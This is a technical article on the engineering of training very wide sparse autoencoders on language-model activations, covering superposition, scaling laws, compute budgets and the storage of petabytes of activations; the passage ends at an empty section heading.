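# Training sparse autoencoders at the scale of frontier language models: the engineering

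## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it had to be large

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on the numbers a language model computes internally, to split them into parts a person can understand. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer what a trained network computes. In 2023 the best-known results came from very small language models. In 2024 the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the method to much larger ones, and Anthropic's widest autoencoder had about 34 million hidden units. The mathematics changed rather little, and much of the difficulty lay in getting such a wide network to train at all.

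### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token, the model computes a vector of d numbers at each layer, called the token's activation at that layer. Anthropic and OpenAI took their activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

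The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each number to mean anything on its own, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is more reason to expect meaning from individual neurons in the MLP layers, the blocks between the attention layers, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

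One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents each feature, meaning a concept or property of the text such as "this is Arabic script", as a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. By using these extra directions, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so that when one is present, others look faintly present too. This interference is low if most features are absent most of the time, because few are present to interfere.

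*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present often, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones, with some interference. In a slightly larger version, the extra features first appeared in pairs, with one direction the exact negative of the other. These results show that superposition can occur, but not how much of it a real language model contains, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Real models are certainly under pressure to use superposition, though, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream therefore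 carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

### The network and its loss

If the hypothesis holds, the task is to work out which few directions make up an activation, and how much of each. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical at this size. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic approximate methods before settling on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it scales easily to billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself cannot use. An autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be able to recover roughly what such a layer could.

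In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation x into a vector z of n numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has n rows and d columns, $W_{dec}$ has d rows and n columns, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Each of the n entries of z is a latent. Row i of the encoder works as a detector for latent i, and column i of the decoder is that latent's direction. The number n is the width of the autoencoder. Training lowers the loss

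$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ. The penalty pushes most latents to zero.

A case with d = 2 and n = 4 is small enough to work by hand. In this example, each feature, when present, adds 5 times its direction to the activation. Each encoder row is 5 times the matching decoder direction, every encoder bias is −20, and $b_{pre}$ is zero. The input is x = (3, 4), which is the third feature on its own.

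| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder row | Row times x | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | (4, −3) | 0 | −20 | 0 |

Only latent 3 is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with no error. The other three features are also reconstructed without error when each appears alone, so four features fit into two dimensions.

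The L1 penalty matters because x also equals 3 times direction 1 plus 4 times direction 2. That description has a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, against 5 for latent 3 alone, so training favours the single latent. The penalty also makes the reconstruction a little too small. With λ = 0.1, for example, the loss is slightly lower if latent 3 is 4.95 instead of 5. For this and other reasons, later designs such as TopK and JumpReLU dropped the L1 penalty. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

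An autoencoder can also lower its penalty without becoming sparser. Halving the value of latent 3 and doubling its decoder column leaves the output unchanged but halves that latent's penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column.

The toy example fails when features 1 and 2 occur together. The activation is then (5, 5), but latent 3 takes the value 15 even though its feature is absent, and the decoder returns (14, 17). Two dimensions are too few for the feature directions to all be nearly perpendicular. In thousands of dimensions they can be much closer to perpendicular, so false signals like this one are usually small enough for the bias to remove, provided that few features are active at once.

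In the toy example, the latents match the features because the example was set up that way. In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features, and Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a satisfactory definition of one. Much of the literature says "feature" for both things, but it helps to keep "latent" for the unit that the autoencoder learns and "feature" for the concept that the unit may or may not capture. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The neuron that tracked this latent most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages. This is good evidence that the latent picks up something real. But it was inactive on some occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead, so several latents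 were sharing what a person would call one feature.

### Why width matters

An autoencoder with too few latents leaves out rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues studied this on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time, with autoencoders of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To test for a concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that ended on it and took the five most active latents. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation picked out the concept specifically. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the 34-million-latent autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them.

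They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared whether each concept had a latent with how often its word appeared in a stand-in for the training data. Wider autoencoders covered rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. (The largest autoencoder had only about 12 million working latents, because the rest had gone dead.) If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with roughly a billion working latents. If a latent forms only after its concept has appeared some fixed number of times, the number of training tokens needed also rises in proportion to the number of latents.

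This is probably the best argument for size, but it is based on single words in four well-defined categories, and it extrapolates to about 100 times the size of the largest dictionary. A dictionary can also represent a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

A wider dictionary splits some concepts among more latents as well as adding new ones. A single San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary became two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart near the same spot in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had already found hundreds of latents for the word "the", with separate ones for physics and mathematics, and suspected that the question of the correct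 number of features may have no good answer. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced that work in October 2023, compared the number of latents to a knob that sets the resolution. By that analogy, a wider dictionary gives a finer picture, with no obvious point at which to stop, but the finer picture may or may not be more useful.

A larger subject model, which is the language model under study, also requires a larger autoencoder. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture, and held the number of active latents at 32 per token. The larger the subject model, the more latents the autoencoder needed to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse, so each further increase in width reduced the error by less. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated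 that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents, at least 60 times as many as in the largest autoencoder the company had trained.

### From one layer to GPT-4

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published work on about the simplest language model in which the problem still arises, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion of its activations, and did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The small scale was convenient because a one-layer model probably has fewer features to find, and because each run took little compute, which let them try many settings.

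For an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have a million latents. Each latent would need 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, for a total of 20 billion parameters to study one layer. Many of the features would be rare, so the autoencoder might have to see a substantial part of the subject model's own training text. Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that training the autoencoder could cost more than training the subject model had. They were still hopeful, because what remained looked like a "difficult engineering and scaling problem", and large AI companies are good at solving those. Anthropic also said publicly that, for the first time, it felt the next primary obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

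That was a guess. The activations of large models might have been organised in a way that the method could not handle. Templeton and colleagues framed their project by asking whether "pragmatic questions of engineering" or some deeper difference in large models would stop the approach from carrying over. In May 2024 they reported that neither had. Their widest autoencoder, trained on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, had 33,554,432 latents, 256 times as many as the widest one from October 2023. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute. Their loss was still squared error plus an L1 penalty.

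In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of its latents were dead, which leaves about 15 million live latents against Anthropic's 12 million, so the total widths are a poor guide to which dictionary was larger in practice. Subject models have kept growing since then. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

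### An odd network to train

A sparse autoencoder keeps nearly all of its parameters in two matrices with one nonlinearity in between, whereas a large language model spreads its parameters over dozens of layers. The widest autoencoder needs 67 billion weights for every thousand dimensions of Sonnet's residual stream, but Anthropic did not publish the number of dimensions. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, the autoencoders for small models had run on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. Those for commercial models did not fit on one, so the team had to decide how to distribute the parameters over many chips.

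The training data also differs from a language model's. A language model trains on token numbers, which are integers of two to four bytes each. An autoencoder trains on activations, which take up 20,000 bytes per token at 10,000 dimensions and two bytes per number. Activations can't be downloaded from the web, so someone has to run the subject model over the text to produce them.

On an average token, fewer than 300 of Anthropic's 34 million latents were active. The decoder needs only the columns for those latents, so an ordinary matrix multiplication spends almost all of its computation multiplying by zero. A basic encoder has no such shortcut, because it must compute all 34 million values to find which are positive. A latent at zero also receives no gradient from the loss, so it learns nothing from that token. On average, each latent was active on fewer than one in 110,000 tokens.

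## Decide how large a run to pay for

Before collecting any activations, a team has to choose the width n and the number of training tokens, because their product determines most of the cost. It also has to choose k, the number of latents active on each token, which hardly affects the cost but changes how much extra width helps.

### What a run costs

The encoder and the decoder each have $n \times d$ weights, so the autoencoder has about $2nd$ parameters. Applying one of these matrices to a vector takes $nd$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2nd$ operations. Training without shortcuts needs six matrix products of this size for every token. Two are the forward passes through the encoder and the decoder, and the other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the offset $b_{pre}$. The total is $12nd$ operations per token.

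Language models follow the same rule of thumb. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, counts 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and triples that to cover the backward pass. At 6 operations per parameter, an autoencoder with 2*nd* parameters again needs 12*nd* operations per token.

The running example is a hypothetical run with the same width and token count as OpenAI's largest autoencoder. OpenAI did not publish the number of dimensions in GPT-4's residual stream, so the value of d is a plausible guess for a large model.

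| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Width | n = 2^24 | 16.8 million latents |
| Dimensions | d = 2^13 | 8,192 |
| Parameters | 2nd | 275 billion |
| Operations per token | 12nd | 1.65 × 10^12 |
| Training tokens | T | 40 billion |
| Total operations | 12ndT | 6.6 × 10^22 |

This autoencoder has more parameters than GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but it trains on 40 billion tokens rather than GPT-3's 300 billion, so it needs about a fifth of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations. That is a modest amount today. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates 5.4 × 10^22 operations for Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, and 1.3 × 10^24 for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion. If an accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the autoencoder run would take about 46,000 accelerator-hours and cost about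 $115,000. Kernels that skip inactive latents can reduce the arithmetic by up to a factor of six, while failed runs and searches for good settings raise the total cost.

The subject model's forward passes over the 40 billion tokens take additional compute, at 2 operations per parameter per token. If the subject model has 70 billion parameters, also a hypothetical figure, the forward passes take 5.6 × 10^21 operations, about a twelfth of the compute for the autoencoder. They take less if the computation stops at the layer under study.

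For narrow dictionaries, the subject model accounts for most of the cost. With dense training, running the subject model costs more than training the autoencoder if the subject model has more than three times as many parameters. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents and the same d has only 2.1 billion parameters, so producing each activation would cost eleven times as much as training on it. A team that trains many small dictionaries therefore has a strong reason to store and reuse activations. For one very wide dictionary, most of the money goes to training the autoencoder, at least until better kernels make that cheaper.

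### The best loss for a budget

For a fixed d, a team can use the same compute to train a wide autoencoder for few steps or a narrow one for many. Anthropic proposed choosing between them with scaling laws, as language-model developers do, by training many small autoencoders, finding the trend and extrapolating. Its first results, in *Circuits Updates* (2024), came from the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The researchers varied width and number of steps while holding the other settings fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

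Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. Over the range they tested, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best width and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. Since compute is proportional to their product, the two exponents must add up to one. If they were 0.55 and 0.45, for example, the best way to use 100 times as much compute would be to train 12.6 times as many latents for 7.9 times as many steps. Each activation was used only once, so the amount of data grew in proportion to the number of steps.

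Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to set the length of the 34-million-latent run. They warned that at larger budgets, the optimal width might no longer grow faster than the optimal number of training steps. They also expected the details to depend on the subject model and the layer, so a new team should probably run its own sweep instead of using another team's exponents.

A bigger problem is that the sweep optimises the training loss. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, provided that the L1 coefficient was reasonable, but they called the loss an imperfect proxy. The 34-million-latent run used the number of steps that the rule gave, and almost two thirds of its latents were still dead at the end. So a run can reach a low loss for its budget and still waste most of its width.

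### Training to convergence

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished two ways of setting the token budget. The first, L(C), is Anthropic's approach of minimizing error for a given amount of compute, whether or not the autoencoder has finished learning. The second, L(N), is to train an autoencoder of a given width until its error has almost stopped falling, regardless of compute. This shows roughly the best reconstruction that the training method can reach at that width.

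They also found a power law for L(C), although the smallest autoencoders were off the trend. But they called the approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A language model's loss directly measures how good its predictions are, which is what its developer cares about. Interpretability researchers want an autoencoder's latents and have little use for the reconstructions that its loss measures.

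Error is also a poor way to compare dictionaries of different widths. If k is 32, specifying which latents are active takes about 430 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The wider dictionary has about 220 more bits per token to describe the activation, so it can reach a lower error even if its latents are no more meaningful. An infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without explaining anything.

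This is a good argument against using L(C) alone, but L(N) requires training to convergence, which takes a lot of compute. The tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, doubling the number of latents takes 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million takes 23 times as many tokens and 3,000 times as much compute.

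Even at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues could not train their 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence because of compute constraints, and they left it out of their L(N) series. They advised aiming for a token budget between L(C) and L(N), which is sensible but leaves a wide range.

The exponent of 0.65 also can't hold forever. If tokens grow more slowly than latents, the number of training examples per latent keeps falling, eventually to almost none. If tokens instead grow in proportion to width, as Templeton and colleagues suggested, the same 128-fold increase in width would take about 16,000 times as much compute, rather than 3,000.

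The two estimates probably differ because common latents contribute most to the reconstruction error, so the error can level off while rare latents are still forming. In the running example with k = 32, the average latent is active on about 76,000 training tokens, but a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only 40 times. A team can plan around the 0.65 exponent if it wants a good reconstruction, but the proportional rule is the safer guess if it is adding latents to find rare concepts.

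### What the joint law predicts

Gao and colleagues also fitted a single formula for the error at convergence as a function of both n and k. Error here is relative to always predicting the average activation, so a useless autoencoder scores 1. With their GPT-4 coefficients filled in, the law is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second, the irreducible loss, depends only on k. Here are the values at two widths and two levels of sparsity:

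| k | Width n | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times wider cuts the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Two thirds of the remaining error is irreducible. Another 128-fold increase, to about two billion latents, would reduce the error only to about 0.24, if the scaling law held that far.

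Extra width reduces the error more when more latents are active. Each doubling of width removes about 11% of the reducible error at k = 32, and 14% at k = 128. Raising k from 32 to 128 in the narrower dictionary lowers the error about two thirds as much as the 128-fold widening does, with almost no extra compute. But it also makes the description of each token four times as long, so a team should fix k according to how it plans to use the latents before it compares widths.

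The law applies only when k is small compared with d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. It also describes autoencoders that have converged, so OpenAI's actual 16-million-latent run should have done somewhat worse than the formula predicts. Gao and colleagues fitted the law at only one layer. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines how the law changes from layer to layer and links the differences to curved structures in the activations.

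Gao and colleagues did not expect an irreducible term, since a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything, but they kept it because it made the fit substantially better. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including some pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional Gaussian data. Error fell with width with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the width therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise, against about 16% on real activations. So the "irreducible" error may be falling, but too slowly to notice or to justify paying for a larger run. The experiment shows that noise could produce an apparently irreducible error, but not that GPT-4's activations contain much noise.

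### New features or more latents for old ones

Scaling can follow a smooth power law even when larger sparse autoencoders don't find new features at a steady rate. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen.

In a simple case, every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent. If the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features. The loss from the features left out then follows a power law, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$, and each new latent represents a new feature.

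But some features may be curved. The day of the week, for example, might lie on a circle, with each day at a different angle. Such a feature is a manifold, a continuous shape that occupies several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of them. An autoencoder might therefore lower its loss more by dividing a common circle into ever shorter arcs than by learning a rare feature.

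To see when this happens, suppose that giving $n_i$ latents to feature i reduces the loss on it as $n_i^{-\beta}$. Minimising the total loss for N latents gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the exponent is shallower than −1 and the latents spread far down the list of features. The number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is steeper than −1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents as N grows. The loss then falls as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of features found grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 128 times wider would find only about 30 times as many features.

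The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a team can't tell from the scaling curve alone which case it is in. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and left all the others discrete. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in real language models depends on α and β, and neither is known. Michaud and colleagues estimated α from how quickly latent frequencies fall in Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because by their own definition the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They also estimated α from the scaling exponents of language models and got 0.07 to 0.34, but described this estimate as highly speculative.

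β depended on the shape of the manifold. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of roughly 0.05 and could absorb at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Real features seem to vary in strength, so the second result is probably more relevant, and Michaud and colleagues considered it the strongest argument against the worry.

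Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for signs that many latents share a manifold. The decoder directions of such latents should be nearly parallel. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, few latents had a nearly parallel neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one dictionary the researchers examined, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were much more common in Inception-v1, an image model, but they could have been duplicates.

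Michaud and colleagues left the question open. The evidence is somewhat against heavy waste in language models, but it comes from toy shapes and dictionaries far narrower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Templeton and colleagues found that wider dictionaries cover rarer concepts, which fits the optimistic case, although we would expect some of this in the pessimistic case too. The cheapest protection is to check a few medium-sized dictionaries before paying for a large one, counting how many new concepts each increase in width adds and how many latents have a near-parallel neighbour.

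### The price of finding everything

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, even at the one layer they studied. They judged that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They gave no calculation, but the running example suggests they were right.

Suppose the subject model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training it took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training 80 copies of the example autoencoder, one per layer, would take 5.3 × 10^24, more than four fifths as much, and would give only 16.8 million latents per layer.

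Widening the autoencoder at a single layer 64-fold would give it about a billion latents. If tokens grow as n^0.65, the run needs 600 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10^25 operations, ten times the compute used to train the subject model. If tokens grow in proportion to width, it needs 43 times that compute. Even with a sixfold saving from kernels, the smaller estimate would exceed the compute used to train the subject model. That estimate also starts from a budget of 40 billion tokens, which was too small for OpenAI's autoencoder to converge.

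Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field "must find significantly more efficient algorithms". Like Gao and colleagues, they suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models. A small network would send each token to one part of the dictionary, so the encoder wouldn't have to compute every latent. Another suggestion was to learn rare features from less data by using gradients, which carry information about each direction's effect on the model's output. Anthropic had briefly tried a version of this on a one-layer transformer, and the latents seemed about as good as normal ones, but it did not treat that as a real test.

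### Ways to spend less

One way to save money is to train dictionaries of moderate width. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, but dictionaries of about a million latents cover only the residual stream at four layers per model. For researchers who want to trace a computation through a model, this coverage is probably more useful than one enormous dictionary at one layer.

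McDougall and colleagues also shortened training for the suite's chat-model autoencoders. A chat model is made by further training a base model, which was trained only to predict text, and the two have similar activations. The researchers therefore started each chat-model autoencoder from the finished weights of the one for the matching base model. They fine-tuned it on conversations, using user prompts from two public datasets and replies generated by the Gemma models themselves. Compared with starting afresh, this sped up convergence and made the sparsity easier to control. It also lets others compare the two dictionaries latent by latent. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most latents would carry over.

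Templeton and colleagues took a different shortcut. They studied the chat version of Sonnet but trained their autoencoders on text similar to its pretraining data, with no chat-formatted conversations. The latents still worked on conversations, and even responded to images of the concepts they represented. But the team considered the mismatch a limitation and wanted to use more representative data in future.

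The other route is to use fewer tokens. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of autoencoder on three language models with budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction with much less data was often close to that of the 500-million-token version, but the latents took longer to settle. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. This supports the suspicion that error levels off before the dictionary is finished. Random samples of text generally gave better reconstructions, while deliberately diverse samples often gave latents that were easier to explain automatically.

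The token budget in the running example is 80 times the largest of these, so the results are weak evidence of how many tokens a dictionary of 16 million latents needs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) offers a more general approach. It models how the value of training tokens depends on the diversity of the activations and the width of the dictionary, adapting a method from language-model research that counts repeated text for less than new text. The law holds sparsity fixed, so a team still has to choose k by other means.

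The largest claimed saving comes from changing the algorithm. In ordinary training, rare latents learn slowly because they are seldom active. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that rescales the updates so that, in theory, rare and common latents learn at the same rate. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a procedure that refines its estimate of the active latents over several steps, so that overlapping latents compete to explain the input.

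On Gemma 2 2B, individual latents in a BeFOND dictionary of 524,000 latents detected known concepts as well as those in Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width. The BeFOND dictionary had trained on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. BeFOND's scores also kept improving as the width rose from 16,000 to 524,000, while those of the standard designs mostly levelled off.

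Cutting tokens a thousandfold cuts compute by less than that, because each refinement step has to use the dictionary again. Matching scores on known concepts also doesn't show that the rest of the dictionary has converged, and Ghosh and Mathai's results are a reason to check. But if the advantage survives at 16 million latents, then most of the tokens budgeted in 2024 were needed only because of the training method.

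## Collect, store and shuffle the activations

The 40 billion tokens of the running example take up 160 GB at four bytes per token, which fits on a laptop. The activations that the subject model computes from them take up thousands of times as much space, and most of the engineering at this step deals with their size.

### From gigabytes to petabytes

A token number only identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. The activation also depends on the text before the token, so the same word has a different activation in each context. Storing each activation takes d numbers. At d = 8,192, that is 16 kilobytes per token with 16-bit numbers and 33 kilobytes with 32-bit ones.

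Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave a detailed public account of handling data on this scale. They trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and stored all activations as 32-bit numbers. Gemma 2 9B has d = 3,584, so 8 billion tokens from one place in the network need

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

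Lieberum and colleagues round the result to 100 TiB (a tebibyte, or TiB, is about 10% more than a terabyte). They collected activations at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Activations from the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B and the 78 in Gemma 2 2B took up about 17 PiB (a pebibyte is 1,024 TiB). Longer runs, a larger model and some spare tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

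| Data | Tokens | Numbers per token | Bytes per number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, text | 40 billion | 1 | 4 | 160 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B, one site | 8 billion | 3,584 | 4 | 115 TB |
| Running example, 16-bit | 40 billion | 8,192 | 2 | 655 TB |
| Running example, 32-bit | 40 billion | 8,192 | 4 | 1.3 PB |

For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of activations, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of its 27-billion-parameter model, while the first suite covered only three layers of a model that size.

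### Save the activations or regenerate them

A team can avoid storing all this by running the subject model during training and discarding each activation after use. Small projects often do this with a buffer in memory. The subject model fills the buffer, and the program shuffles it and draws training batches. When half of the activations have been used, the subject model refills the buffer from new text and the program shuffles it again. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a variant for Qwen3-8B that keeps 512 random tokens from each text and discards the rest, so that the buffer covers more texts.

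The drawback is that every new training run has to regenerate the activations from the subject model. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, but favoured regenerating when disk space is too small, disks are too slow to keep up with training, or the team already knows its settings. DeepMind did not know its settings in advance because its researchers wanted to try different levels of sparsity and retrain autoencoders at will.

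The comparison can give a different result for a team that rents its hardware. The table below keeps the earlier accelerator assumptions (4 × 10^14 operations per second at $2.50 an hour) and adds a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. The last row uses the speed Goodfire measured on Kimi K2 Thinking, where ten machines with eight GPUs each took six hours to collect 3 billion activations, or about 33 TB after compression.

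| Subject model | Regenerate once | Store for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one site | $250 | $2,300 |
| Running example, 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | $9,700 | $13,100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | $1,200 | $660 |

At these prices, even ten days of storage for Gemma 2 9B costs three times as much as regenerating the data, the opposite of DeepMind's result. DeepMind probably had much cheaper disks, or much less efficient forward passes, than those in the table. Saving activations looks better for larger subject models, because the cost of a forward pass grows with the number of parameters, while the cost of storage grows only with d. It also looks better the more often a team reuses the data. In the running example, saving becomes cheaper with the third training run in a month.

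Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for training time in *CLT-Forge*. Reading saved activations was faster than computing them, so saving them reduced total training time after enough reuses, and after fewer if many machines wrote the cache in parallel.

A team that already knows its training settings can also run the subject model once and train many autoencoders from the same pass. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training the autoencoders for all of a model's chosen layers simultaneously so that they can share a pass. Regenerating activations this way takes much less compute per autoencoder, but all the autoencoders have to fit in memory at once, which is hard when they are very wide.

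### Copy activations out of a running model

Large language models usually run on inference servers, programs that process many requests quickly. Goodfire modified one called SGLang to collect activations, and estimated that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware.

GPUs produce activations faster than a disk can reliably store them. If the model waited for each write, it would be idle much of the time. Goodfire's program therefore copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which is quick, and lets the model continue. A separate thread then moves the copy to main memory, and another compresses it and writes it to disk.

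The second difficulty is recording where each activation came from. To keep the GPUs busy, the server joins unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so the program that writes to disk has to separate the texts again. Goodfire also saved time by running the model on existing text instead of having it generate new text, because a model can process all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to generate them one at a time.

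### Keep the trainers supplied

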